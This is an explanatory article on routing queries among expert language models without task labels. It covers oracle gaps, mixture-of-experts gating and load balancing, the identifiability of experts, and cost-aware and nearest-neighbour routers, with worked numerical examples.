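# Routing a query to the right expert model when nobody names the task

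## What does it mean to route a query without a task label?

Suppose a company's internal website has a single text box connected to three language models, one strong at mathematics, one at code and one at contracts. Users submit a half-finished proof, a bug report with forty lines of code, and a clause from a supply contract that they want explained. They don't say what kind of help they want, and the page has no menu for choosing it. Software has to choose a model for each query using only the text.

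A *query* is one input that needs an answer or an action. An *expert* is any candidate that could handle it, and a *specialist* is an expert that does much better on some kinds of task than on others. The *pool* is the set of N experts to choose from, and the *router* is whatever chooses among them. A *task label* is outside information about the kind of task a query belongs to, such as a menu choice or the name of the department that sent it. When the label is missing, the query still belongs to some kind of task, but the task is *latent*, so the router must infer it or choose an expert without knowing it.

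A router can choose an expert without a task label. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most routers for language models as a predictor followed by a selector. The predictor scores each expert by its estimated chance of answering the query correctly. The selector picks the expert with the highest score, sometimes after subtracting a penalty for price. Neither step has to identify the task, so a request for a proof can reach the right model even if no part of the system classifies it as mathematics.

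Routing is a version of the algorithm selection problem, which John Rice formulated in 1976. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) surveys later work and reports that for practically every hard computational problem studied closely, different algorithms do best on different instances, so it helps to choose an algorithm for each instance. Language models show the same pattern. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models on 21 datasets, reports strong complementarity, meaning that the models fail on different queries.

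*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) gives a fairly clean measure of how much accuracy drops when the task label is missing. The experiment split a standard set of handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and trained a small network on one pair after another. With the label, the network is told which pair it is looking at and only has to decide between two digits. Without the label, it has to decide among all ten. A network with no special protection against forgetting scored 87% with the label and 20% without. Some of that drop is expected, since random guessing is right half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. But when the network was trained on all the pairs together, accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 97.9%. The missing label therefore probably lowered accuracy mostly where training had never required the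 network to tell one pair from another. One method in the comparison reserved a random sub-network for each task. It scored 99.1% with the label but could not run without it, because the label determined which units to switch on.

A pool of specialists often resembles that last method. Different people trained the experts on different data, and none of the experts was trained to distinguish its own queries from those meant for another expert. The router has to make that distinction.

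### Three kinds of expert

The word "expert" can refer to things of very different sizes. The smallest are sub-networks inside one model. In a mixture-of-experts network, a design that goes back to 1991, some layers contain many parallel blocks, and a small component called the *gate* picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers usually train the blocks and the gate together, and they don't assign the blocks subjects beforehand. Each block only turns one set of internal numbers into another, so an engineer can't give it the contract clause and grade its answer.

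Adapters, the middle case, are small sets of added weights that specialise a shared base model. Loading a different adapter turns the same base into a different expert. Yadav, Raffel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Model MoErging*, explain that because adapters take little compute to train and are easy to share, contributors who don't coordinate with each other have produced a large supply of them. These contributors typically share the weights without the training data, so whoever assembles the pool may have hundreds of experts and only a rough idea of what each is good for.

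The experts can also be whole models, often from competing companies, each with its own price and behavior. Robot control policies belong in this group too. A policy is a program that turns what a robot's camera shows into movements, and the query is the scene plus an instruction. *RoboRouter* (2026) describes a router that scores every policy in a pool on the scene and instruction, then runs the one with the highest score. *SWAP* (2026) repeats the choice at every decision step, so one policy might reach for a cup and another might grip it.

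Methods across the field differ in how often they choose an expert, and Yadav and colleagues distinguish routing per step, per example and per task. A gate typically works per step, while the text box needs one decision per query. Routing per task means using one expert for everything of a given kind, which is easy only when somebody supplies the label. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, add that a fixed assignment of tasks to experts also assumes that the designer knows beforehand what each expert specialises in. The query's task and the experts' strengths can therefore both be unknown, and they need different remedies. A test set with marked answers helps identify the experts' strengths, and it can be used long before the query arrives.

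### Ten queries and three models

This invented example defines the remaining terms precisely. Models A, B and C have each answered the same ten queries, and someone has graded the answers. The last column shows the results of a lookup by task, which sends all mathematics queries to A, all code queries to B and all contract queries to C.

| Query | Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lookup by task |
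|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mathematics | right | wrong | right | A: right |
| 2 | mathematics | right | right | wrong | A: right |
| 3 | mathematics | right | wrong | wrong | A: right |
| 4 | mathematics | wrong | right | wrong | A: wrong |
| 5 | code | right | right | right | B: right |
| 6 | code | right | right | wrong | B: right |
| 7 | code | wrong | right | wrong | B: right |
| 8 | contract | right | wrong | right | C: right |
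| 9 | contract | wrong | wrong | right | C: right |
| 10 | contract | wrong | wrong | wrong | C: wrong |
| Total right | | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Model A is the *best single model*: the expert with the highest average score, used for everything. It gets six. The *oracle* is an imaginary router that learns afterwards which experts were right and picks one of them. It gets nine, since only query 10 defeats the whole pool. The *oracle gap* is the difference between the two:

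oracle gap = P(at least one expert is right) − P(the best single model is right)

Here the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, or three queries in ten. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) point out in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the gap also equals the share of queries that the best single model gets wrong and some other expert gets right, which is often a more convenient way to count it. In the table, those are queries 4, 7 and 9.

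The lookup recovers queries 7 and 9 but not query 4, a mathematics problem that only B, the code specialist, can solve. Sending all mathematics to B would recover query 4 but lose queries 1 and 3. To recover query 4 without losing others, a router needs a feature that separates it from the other three mathematics queries, and such a feature may not exist. The table shows that B was right, but not whether anyone could have known so in advance.

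Shihab and colleagues make this precise by defining the best average score a router can achieve with a given signal, meaning the information it receives before it chooses. This score lies between those of the best single model and the oracle. A router achieves it by always using the expert with the best chance of success given the signal's value. If the signal is the task label, the total for the table is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the lookup already makes the best possible use of the label. A richer signal might reach nine, the most any router can score by picking one of these answers.

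The lookup needs a task label, but users don't supply one when they type into a text box. The router must guess the task, and it can guess wrong. Suppose it mistakes query 7, a bug in billing software, for a contract question, and query 9, a clause about software licences, for a code question. Both go to an expert that fails on them, and the score falls from eight to six, which is no better than sending every query to A. Picking models at random would average five, so a poor router can easily do worse than using A alone.

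*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) reports a real table of this kind, with fourteen models, 294 questions and seven task types. The best single model missed 29 questions that some other model answered correctly. Using one fixed model per task type recovered 21 of them, and seven of the remaining eight were coding problems. These proportions are close to the invented ones. However, Lee chose the model for each task type and scored it on the same questions, which inflates the lookup's score, and the lookup was given the true task type every time.

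A model can also be marked "right" in such a table partly by luck. Language models usually draw their answers at random from a distribution, so a second run can give different marks. Suppose each of three models has an even chance of solving a certain problem, independently of the others. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8, so the oracle scores 7/8 on average, while a router that commits to one model scores 1/2 whichever it picks. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that better routing could close the whole oracle gap. Even with settings meant to make the outputs repeat, about 5% of the marks changed when Lee ran the full table twice.

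### What the router can go on

A router can draw on three sources of information, and each costs more than the one before.

Routing on the query alone generally takes the least computation. A small classifier reads the text, may compare it with past queries whose results were recorded, and picks one expert, which runs once. *Doing More with Less*, by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, finds that most current methods choose a model before any has generated output, and that this is generally more economical. Companies now sell this kind of routing as a service. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* describes one such product, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports on another, in which a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. None of these criteria is a subject area, so the router mostly selects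 for how capable a model the request needs. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, its success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

Another source of information is the start of each expert's answer. Each expert begins answering the query and is stopped early, and the router measures something about the fragment. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) proposes the version that needs the least computation. A language model produces its first token from a probability distribution, and if nearly all the probability sits on one token, that may be an early sign of confidence in the whole answer. This suits classification, where the first token can be the answer, better than a proof, where the first token might be "Let". For long reasoning the evidence is mixed. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) took 512 attempts at each question from one model, Qwen3-8B,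 and tracked a measure of the model's certainty over the course of each attempt. Correct and incorrect attempts began to differ early, but the gap became noticeable only after about 2,000 tokens. Comparing the openings of different models is harder than comparing attempts by one model, because a level of certainty that is high for one model may be ordinary for another.

*Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an intermediate design that chooses a model without running any expert. It trains a router to predict an internal representation of the response each model would give, and to choose based on those predictions. This takes about as much compute as reading the query alone, but the router's information still comes only from the query and from past responses.

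Finished answers give a router the most information, but they also take the most computation to get. One way to get them is to run every expert and compare the results. Another is a *cascade*, which *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes as trying smaller and faster models first and moving up to larger ones only when an answer looks insufficient. Both methods need a *checker*, a procedure that decides, perfectly or with errors, whether an answer is right. Some queries have a good checker. For example, the programmer who sent the bug report can run the tests. But there is no such test for three conflicting readings of a contract clause, and having all three does not by itself show which is correct.

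Suppose, for illustration, that a full answer takes 2,000 tokens and a look at an expert's opening takes the first 100. With three experts, choosing from the query alone uses 2,000 tokens, plus a little computation for the router. Generating three openings and letting the chosen expert finish uses 300 + 1,900 = 2,200 tokens, and running all three to the end uses 6,000. With fifty experts, the totals are 2,000, 6,900 and 100,000. These totals exclude reading the query, which every expert that starts must do and which may take most of the computation when the query is a forty-page contract.

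The main obstacle to trying every model is sometimes time, hardware or side effects rather than money. Kerschke and colleagues note that running N algorithms in parallel finishes almost as soon as running only the oracle's choice but requires N processors, while running them in turn on one processor takes about N times as long. The problem is worse for a robot because an attempt changes the scene, so if one policy knocks over a cup, the next policy faces a different query.

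A *trial* means running one expert once and observing either the start of its output or the finished answer. Choosing an expert from the query alone takes no trials before the decision, while running all N experts takes N. Anyone with a pool of experts and no task labels faces three questions. Can a router predict the right expert from the query well enough to skip the trials? When it can't, for which queries is it worth trying every expert? And if some trials are needed but not all N, how few are enough to find an expert that gets the query right?

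## How does a mixture-of-experts network choose, and do its experts match tasks?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts network start out almost interchangeable and become different during training, normally without task labels. Most of the largest language models now contain mixture-of-experts layers, so this is probably the most common form of routing without labels. It is much less clear whether the experts correspond to anything a person would call a task.

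### Making the experts compete

In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a system of several small networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training examples. Every expert receives the same input. The gate usually receives it too, and computes a score sᵢ for each expert i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

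gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Whether the experts specialise depends on the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs and penalised the error of the blend. If d is the correct output and oᵢ is the output of expert i, that loss is

E = ‖d − Σᵢ gᵢoᵢ‖²

It pushes each expert to correct whatever error the others leave, so many experts end up contributing to every example. Jacobs and colleagues replaced it with a loss that compares each expert's own output with the correct one:

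E = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

This loss is low when the gate puts most of its weight on an expert whose output is close to d. The other experts' outputs then hardly affect the loss.

The gate's update follows in a few lines. Write eᵢ = exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²) for how well expert i fits the example, and L = Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ, so that E = −log L. Raising the score sᵢ raises gᵢ at the rate gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) and lowers every other weight gⱼ at the rate gᵢgⱼ. Adding up these effects gives ∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢeᵢ − gᵢL, and dividing by L gives

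∂(log L)/∂sᵢ = rᵢ − gᵢ, where rᵢ = gᵢeᵢ / L

*A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (Jacobs and Jordan) interprets the two terms as probabilities. The weight gᵢ is the probability that expert i is the right one, given only the input, and rᵢ is the same probability once the correct answer is also known. Each update moves gᵢ towards rᵢ, so the gate gives more weight to the experts that best predicted the correct answer.

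If two experts start with weights of 0.5 each, and their outputs lie at distances 1 and 2 from the correct answer, then e₁ ≈ 0.61 and e₂ ≈ 0.14, which gives r₁ ≈ 0.82 and r₂ ≈ 0.18. Expert 1's score rises in proportion to 0.32, and expert 2's falls by the same amount. Each expert also changes in proportion to rᵢ(d − oᵢ), which has size 0.82 for expert 1 and 0.36 for expert 2. The better expert therefore learns more from the example and improves further on similar ones. A simpler loss, the average of the experts' separate squared errors, would have changed the worse expert twice as fast as the better one. Jacobs and colleagues found that this simpler loss works, but less well.

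So the correct answer takes the place of a task label during training, but afterwards the gate chooses experts using only the input.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the design on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. Each expert could only separate vowels with a straight line. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same share as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the training data. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Then small differences between them grew, and they specialised in different pairs of easily confused vowels. Each mixture had four or eight experts, but in every run all but two or three ended with a weight of practically zero.

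How the experts divide the work depends heavily on what the gate receives. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers. When the gate received only the two main resonant frequencies of each vowel, the experts split the vowels roughly by tongue position, and one expert handled all four front vowels. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the experts split the speakers. In a typical run, one expert took 84% of the men, another took 87% of the children, and the women were spread mostly over three experts. This version received no labels for who was a man, a woman or a child. The same recordings therefore support at least two sensible divisions, by vowel and by speaker, and nothing in training favours the one that a person would have labelled.

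### One token through four experts

Modern language models use the same idea in many layers, but each layer runs only a few of its experts instead of running them all as the 1991 system did. This lets a model have a very large number of weights without using them all on every token.

Such a layer receives a token's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the hidden state is (2, −1) and the layer runs the top two of its four experts. The gate stores a list of learned weights for each expert: (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1.5). To score each expert, the gate multiplies that expert's weights by the hidden state, number by number, and adds the results.

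| Expert | Score | Softmax over all four | Weight after keeping the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 |

The layer discards experts 3 and 4 and applies the softmax again to the two remaining scores, which gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. (Some models keep the original probabilities instead.) If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.62 × (1, 0) + 0.38 × (0, 2) = (0.62, 0.76). The network adds this output to the hidden state and passes the sum on. The next mixture-of-experts layer has its own gate and experts, so it selects experts again.

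In a network with twelve of these layers and two active experts in each, a 100-token query leads to 2,400 selections, each for one token rather than the whole query. An expert might be useful mainly for closing brackets, so it could help with a proof, a bug report and a contract clause without specializing in any of them.

### Why the gate needs balancing

In the sparse layer, experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing to the output, so the token gives them no training signal. If the gate gives some experts slightly higher weights early on, those experts improve, the gate raises their weights further, and the rest stay untrained. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as collapse, in which most tokens go to a small subset of the experts. Unused experts did little harm in the vowel system. Nowlan and Hinton even credited them with part of its good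 performance on new speakers, because fewer active weights remained. In a large language model, however, unused experts waste most of the model's capacity.

The standard remedy adds a second loss:

balancing loss = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the gate assigns to it. With four experts and perfectly even use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25 and the loss is 1. If every token goes to expert 1, with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the gate's probability for expert 1. Other methods adjust a bias for each expert, or solve an assignment problem that gives every expert the same number of tokens. *Expert choice* reverses the selection, so each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed budget (*Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, 2025).

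Using the experts equally, however, can conflict with specialisation. Suppose that 60% of queries concern mathematics, 30% code and 10% contracts, and that there is one expert for each. If every expert must receive a third of the queries, the mathematics expert can take at most 33 of the 60 mathematics queries in every hundred, so the other 27 must go to the wrong expert. Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* that exactly equal use rules out exact specialisation whenever the tasks are unevenly mixed.

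Balancing over too little text makes the conflict worse. If a training program balances within one passage of Hebrew, it has to spread closely related tokens over all the experts. Balancing over many passages lets the Hebrew tokens share a few experts while Thai tokens use others. Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations on a small model and found that the amount of text balanced over mattered much more than the balancing method. They then trained three models of 9.6 billion weights, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 passages. All three used their experts about equally evenly, but the models balanced over more passages predicted text better, with the largest gains on specialised material such as mathematics.

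### How good is a learned gate?

A gate's choices are usually hard to judge because nobody knows the best assignment of tokens to experts. Falke and colleagues built a case where a good assignment is fairly obvious. Their training text came in equal parts from Wikipedia in eight languages, including German, Korean, Hebrew and Thai, which they chose because their scripts differ. The model had one mixture layer with 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. It used 50 million of its 270 million weights on each token.

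The researchers then wrote a reference router that uses the language labels. A classifier estimated how clearly each token belonged to one language. The router sent the clearest half of the tokens to the four experts reserved for their language. The gate could send the other half, which included digits, punctuation and names, to any expert. The model with this router predicted held-out text better than the models with any of the learned routers tested. But when the researchers sent *every* token to its language's experts, the model did worse than with learned routing.

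Labels therefore helped, but only for tokens that carry information about the language. Ordinary training failed to find a better assignment, even though the scripts made the languages about as easy to tell apart as natural text allows. Mathematics and contract law share most of their words, so a learned gate may miss more there, or there may be no clean assignment to find. The reference router doesn't show which is true, and it hasn't been proved optimal even for the eight languages.

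Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, tested whether the model needs a separate gate. In their design, a layer with eight experts uses the numbers at eight fixed positions of the hidden state directly as the experts' scores. The layer still selects the top two experts and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The main comparison used a twelve-layer model based on GPT-2, with about 521 million weights. HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

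| Routing | HellaSwag, % | PIQA, % | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 33.3 | 63.0 | 31.6 | 33.6 |
| New random scores each time | 32.8 | 59.6 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| Learned gate | 38.5 | 65.6 | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Gate with fixed random weights | 38.9 | 65.9 | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| Self-Routing | 39.0 | 67.4 | 18.9 | 27.4 |

With random selection, the extra experts brought no benefit, so the choice has to depend on the token. But a gate with fixed weights did about as well as a learned one, probably because the rest of the network learns to arrange its hidden states so that the fixed readout sends tokens to suitable experts. In that sense, Self-Routing still learns to route, but it does so in the rest of the network. It saves only about 74,000 weights (12 × 768 × 8) out of 521 million.

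Self-Routing also used its experts more evenly. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even use, it scored 0.724 against 0.617 for the learned gate, and the busiest expert in a layer received 38% of the routed tokens on average instead of 45%. However, Mohamud and colleagues had switched off the balancing loss in these comparisons, which probably handicaps the learned gate. In a further test on a model with 692 million weights, Self-Routing had a slightly lower validation loss without balancing (2.838 against 2.842), but the learned gate did better with it (2.821 against 2.833). The first difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The second is larger but comes from a single run of each design. At the largest size tested, 2.01 billion weights, the two designs were nearly level without balancing. Leading models are far larger, so it would be premature to conclude that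 they could drop their gates.

### Words, subjects or operations?

The evidence on what experts specialise in looked contradictory for some time. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that a given token went to the same expert whatever the context, and that similar tokens tended to go to the same expert. These assignments seem to have formed very early in training, and they stayed in place even when the model's developers cut code from 52% to 20% of the training data and changed the training objective. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) mentions the same tendency in another open model, OLMoE. Taken alone, these findings would suggest that a gate routes more by the token itself than by subject matter.

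Context does affect which experts are chosen in at least some models. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) traced the word "bank" through a network with 8,192 experts, once in a phrase about a muddy river and once in a phrase about a central bank. In the first two steps that the researchers compared, the two phrases shared only 14% of the experts involved, and those mostly handled grammatical words. The comparison covers one word in two phrases, so it shows that context can change the route but not that it usually does.

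Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in small operations. They used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each had a strong effect, and a second model to test the descriptions on new passages. One typical expert closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. Calling such an expert a mathematics expert would be misleading, even if it is active only in mathematical text, because it does one narrow job there.

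Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They examined individual neurons within the experts of six models and selected the 6.25% that contributed most to each kind of text, such as medicine, code or mathematics. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. So the computation depends on the subject, but the neurons for one subject are spread, unevenly, across experts that also serve others. For a given kind of text, 13–23% of the experts held most of the neurons selected for that kind alone, and the gate sent those experts 4 to 26 percentage points more of its traffic on matching text than on other text.

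Task format mattered too. Multiple-choice questions and free-form writing on the same material shared only about 35% of their top neurons, so two queries on the same subject can rely on rather different parts of the network.

Language is perhaps the most obvious way to divide text, but the gate partly follows shared vocabulary instead. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, trained OLMoE further on seven languages in equal proportions. Clear differences between languages appeared mainly in the final layers, although the researchers had expected experts for individual languages to emerge. In those layers, similar routing was linked more to shared vocabulary than to language family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and took similar routes, while English and Dutch are related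 but share about 9% and took different ones.

All of these models route each token separately. A network can instead make one decision for a whole passage, typically by averaging its tokens' hidden states and sending every token to the same experts. This is closer to choosing one model for a query typed into the text box. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) found that whole-sequence routing can produce specialisation by topic, though only weakly. It also found that token-level routing gained more from a larger number of experts, while sequence-level routing gained more from running more of them at once. One decision per passage makes it easier to say what an expert is for, but the network can no longer send a bracket and a legal term in the same passage to different experts, and the testbed suggests that being able to do so is useful.

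### Can a network give each task its own expert?

Experts in trained networks match human tasks only loosely, though the architecture allows a closer match. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with exactly one expert per task can exist. It defines a task as a set of sentence templates plus a table of facts. One task might have the template "_ is in _" and the facts (Paris, France) and (Madrid, Spain). Another might have "_ is spoken widely in _" and the facts (English, Canada) and (Hindi, India).

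Their Theorem 4.2 concerns any finite collection of such tasks and any error ε > 0. It states that there is a network with one transformer layer, two attention heads and one expert per task, which does two things:

- it sends the opening words of any sentence from a task to that task's expert;
- it puts a total probability above 1 − ε on the valid next words.

An expert needs at most L·T + N neurons, where L is the maximum template length, T is the number of templates for its task, and N is a bound on the number of facts. With five templates of at most ten words and fewer than 300 facts, that is at most 350 neurons. Adding other tasks doesn't make this expert bigger.

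The proof constructs the network by hand. One attention head extracts the template and the current position in it, ignoring the subject, such as "Paris". The other head extracts the subject. The gate reads only the template part. Because the construction makes the template vectors linearly independent, a linear gate can map each of them to any chosen expert, which then continues the template or looks up the missing fact. The argument holds only if templates are recognisable from the words so far. "Paris is" and "English is" become identical once the subject is removed, so a gate that ignores the subject can't separate them before the third word.

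The theorem says that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Nandakumar and colleagues tested the second matter on sentences built from 50 relations in a public knowledge base, with five templates and 200 pairs of names for each relation. When they trained one-layer networks to predict the next word, each task's tokens spread over many experts, and adding the balancing loss didn't change that. They then added a loss that penalises the gate for every token it doesn't send to the expert designated for its task:

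task loss = −(average over tokens of log p), where p is the gate's probability for the designated expert

With this loss, most of each task's tokens went to one expert, but accuracy was about the same under all three kinds of training. That helps explain why ordinary training doesn't align experts with tasks. If spreading a task's tokens across experts predicts the next word equally well, the ordinary loss doesn't favour sending them to one. The task loss also requires a task label for every training sentence.

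### Which expert is the mathematics expert?

Even if training did produce one expert per task, nobody could tell without labels which expert belongs to which task. Salehi and colleagues prove this for a setting where several organisations each hold an unlabelled mixture of the same tasks and send models trained on that mixture to a central server.

The argument swaps the names of two tasks. In one world, the ideal expert for "code" is A and the ideal expert for "contracts" is B. In a second world the names are exchanged, so B is the ideal expert for "code". The queries, answers and trained models are the same in both worlds because the names never appear in them. Any method without labels therefore gives the same answer in both when asked for the code expert. If the weights of A and B are a distance D apart, that answer must be at least D/2 from the ideal code expert in one of the two worlds,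 however much data or computation the method uses.

Another theorem concerns whether the experts can be recovered, even without names. Under the assumptions of Salehi and colleagues, the best single model for a mixture of tasks is a weighted average of the experts for those tasks. With three tasks, the experts form the corners of a triangle, and every organisation's model lies inside it. If all the organisations have a fair amount of every task, their models cluster in the middle, and more than one triangle fits around them. If each task has an organisation that does almost nothing else, those organisations' models mark the corners.

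A modest number of labelled examples is enough to identify the experts. Salehi and colleagues used 1,000 for each of six language tasks to extract and identify the experts, and reached an average accuracy of 82.7%, against 79.8% for the best competing method. Their method still had an advantage with only 100 examples per task.

The missing names often don't matter for a router that only needs good answers. If someone renumbers the experts in a layer and reorders the gate's scores to match, the layer's output stays exactly the same. The gate's update in the 1991 model depends on how close each expert came to the correct answer, not on a task name. The users of the text box don't need names either. Names become necessary when something outside the router refers to particular experts. The server in the federated setting has to identify which experts to average together, and a company may have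 a rule that only an approved expert can answer questions about contracts.

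## How does a router predict which model will answer correctly?

An engineer who adds a router to a pool of finished models can usually observe only their answers and their prices. The predictor therefore uses past answers to estimate p, a model's chance of being right on the new query, and the selector weighs p against the model's cost, c. Lu and colleagues write the result as a utility:

U = (1 − λ)·p − λ·c

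The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the selector considers only accuracy, and at 1 only cost. Suppose costs run on a scale from 0 to 1, and the predictor has scored a cheap and an expensive model on one query:

| Model | p | c | U at λ = 0.1 | U at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| Expensive | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.330 |

The selector chooses the expensive model at λ = 0.1 and the cheap one at λ = 0.3. It switches at λ ≈ 0.17.

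This rule is the best possible one if the estimates are correct. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a fixed budget for the average cost per query, the optimal router picks the model with the lowest expected error plus a constant times its cost. A company should spend extra on the queries where each unit of cost raises p the most, and stop when the budget runs out. The constant is the increase in p per unit of cost at that point, and it is the same for every query. In the formula above it equals λ/(1 − λ), or 0.11 and 0.43 for the two settings. The expensive model adds 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 of accuracy per unit of cost, so it is worth using when the constant is 0.11 but not when it is 0.43.

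*SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a router that rescales quality and cost by their ranges in its training data. If a company using such a scale adds a model ten times as expensive as any other, the old models' rescaled costs shrink to about a tenth of what they were, so the same λ hardly penalises them. *SeLMRoute* also lets the operator remove models before the selector compares scores, which is a simple way to enforce a rule about approved models.

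Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe a selector for database queries that picks the cheapest model whose success rate on similar past queries exceeds a threshold. It sent 81% of queries to GPT-4o and cut costs by a factor of only 1.1. *R2-Router* (2026) instead predicts each model's quality at several levels of spending, so the selector chooses a model and a budget together.

### Paying for the trials in advance

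To train a predictor, engineers usually run every model on every training query and grade the answers. This produces a much longer version of the table with ten queries and three models. *ROUTERBENCH* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) contains one with 405,467 recorded outcomes. Lu and colleagues ran nine models on 302,371 queries to build their training set, which took about 2.7 million runs.

A router that picks one model without trying any on the live query still depends on someone having run every model on every training query beforehand. With three models and 10,000 training queries, the table of results takes 30,000 runs. Running all three models on each live query takes two more runs than routing does, so routing saves runs overall after 15,000 live queries, not counting the work of grading.

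Zhang, Adeshina and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery*, point out that marking answers right or wrong produces many ties among strong models. If the training program breaks these ties by labeling the first model in the list as the best, a router that learns from those labels ends up sending everything to that model. Zhang and colleagues instead used a reward model, a network that gives each answer a graded quality score.

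A company may also have logs in which only one model answered each query. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025) that trains a router on such logs. The method corrects for how the company assigned queries, because a model's average success rate in the logs could be misleading. For example, if staff sent the hardest contracts to model C, its success rate would understate its ability.

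### Nearest neighbours

Most predictors begin with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes from the query. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The simplest predictor finds the k recorded queries whose embeddings are closest to the new query's and averages each model's scores on them.

Suppose a user asks what a clause limiting liability for software faults means, and k is five:

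| Recorded query | Similarity | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence clause on software updates | 0.9 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Liability clause in a hosting contract | 0.8 | right | wrong | right |
| Clause on late delivery of code | 0.8 | right | wrong | right |
| Bug report quoting a service agreement | 0.7 | right | right | wrong |
| Question about warranty law | 0.6 | wrong | wrong | right |
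| Estimated p | | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the three models cost about the same, the selector takes C. Some versions count closer neighbours more by weighting the marks by similarity, which gives the three models estimates of 0.61, 0.18 and 0.82. *How to Choose the Right LLM?* (Riano and Fang, 2025) also blends in each model's average over all training queries. If C's overall average is 0.4, the paper's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 lower its estimate from 0.82 to 0.77.

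Five neighbours give a very rough estimate. If C's true chance is 0.7, the average of five independent marks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.20. With a hundred marks, the standard error falls to about 0.05, but the hundredth neighbour may have little to do with the clause. One neighbour is too few, and Varangot-Reille and colleagues report that routers using only one often do worse than random baselines.

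The method assumes that a model does about equally well on similar queries. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, states this as a condition on the distance d between two queries x₁ and x₂, where u(x, m) is the utility of model m on query x:

if d(x₁, x₂) < δ, then |u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

Here ε(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. Li tested whether queries that lie further apart are less similar in which models do well on them. The correlation between distance and this similarity was −0.815 on a set of science questions and −0.875 on school mathematics. These results are encouraging, but Li grouped the pairs of queries by distance before comparing them, which hides much of the scatter between individual pairs. A request to prove that there are infinitely many primes has nearly the same wording as a request to prove that there are infinitely many *twin* primes, but the first is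 a textbook exercise and the second is a famous hard problem in number theory.

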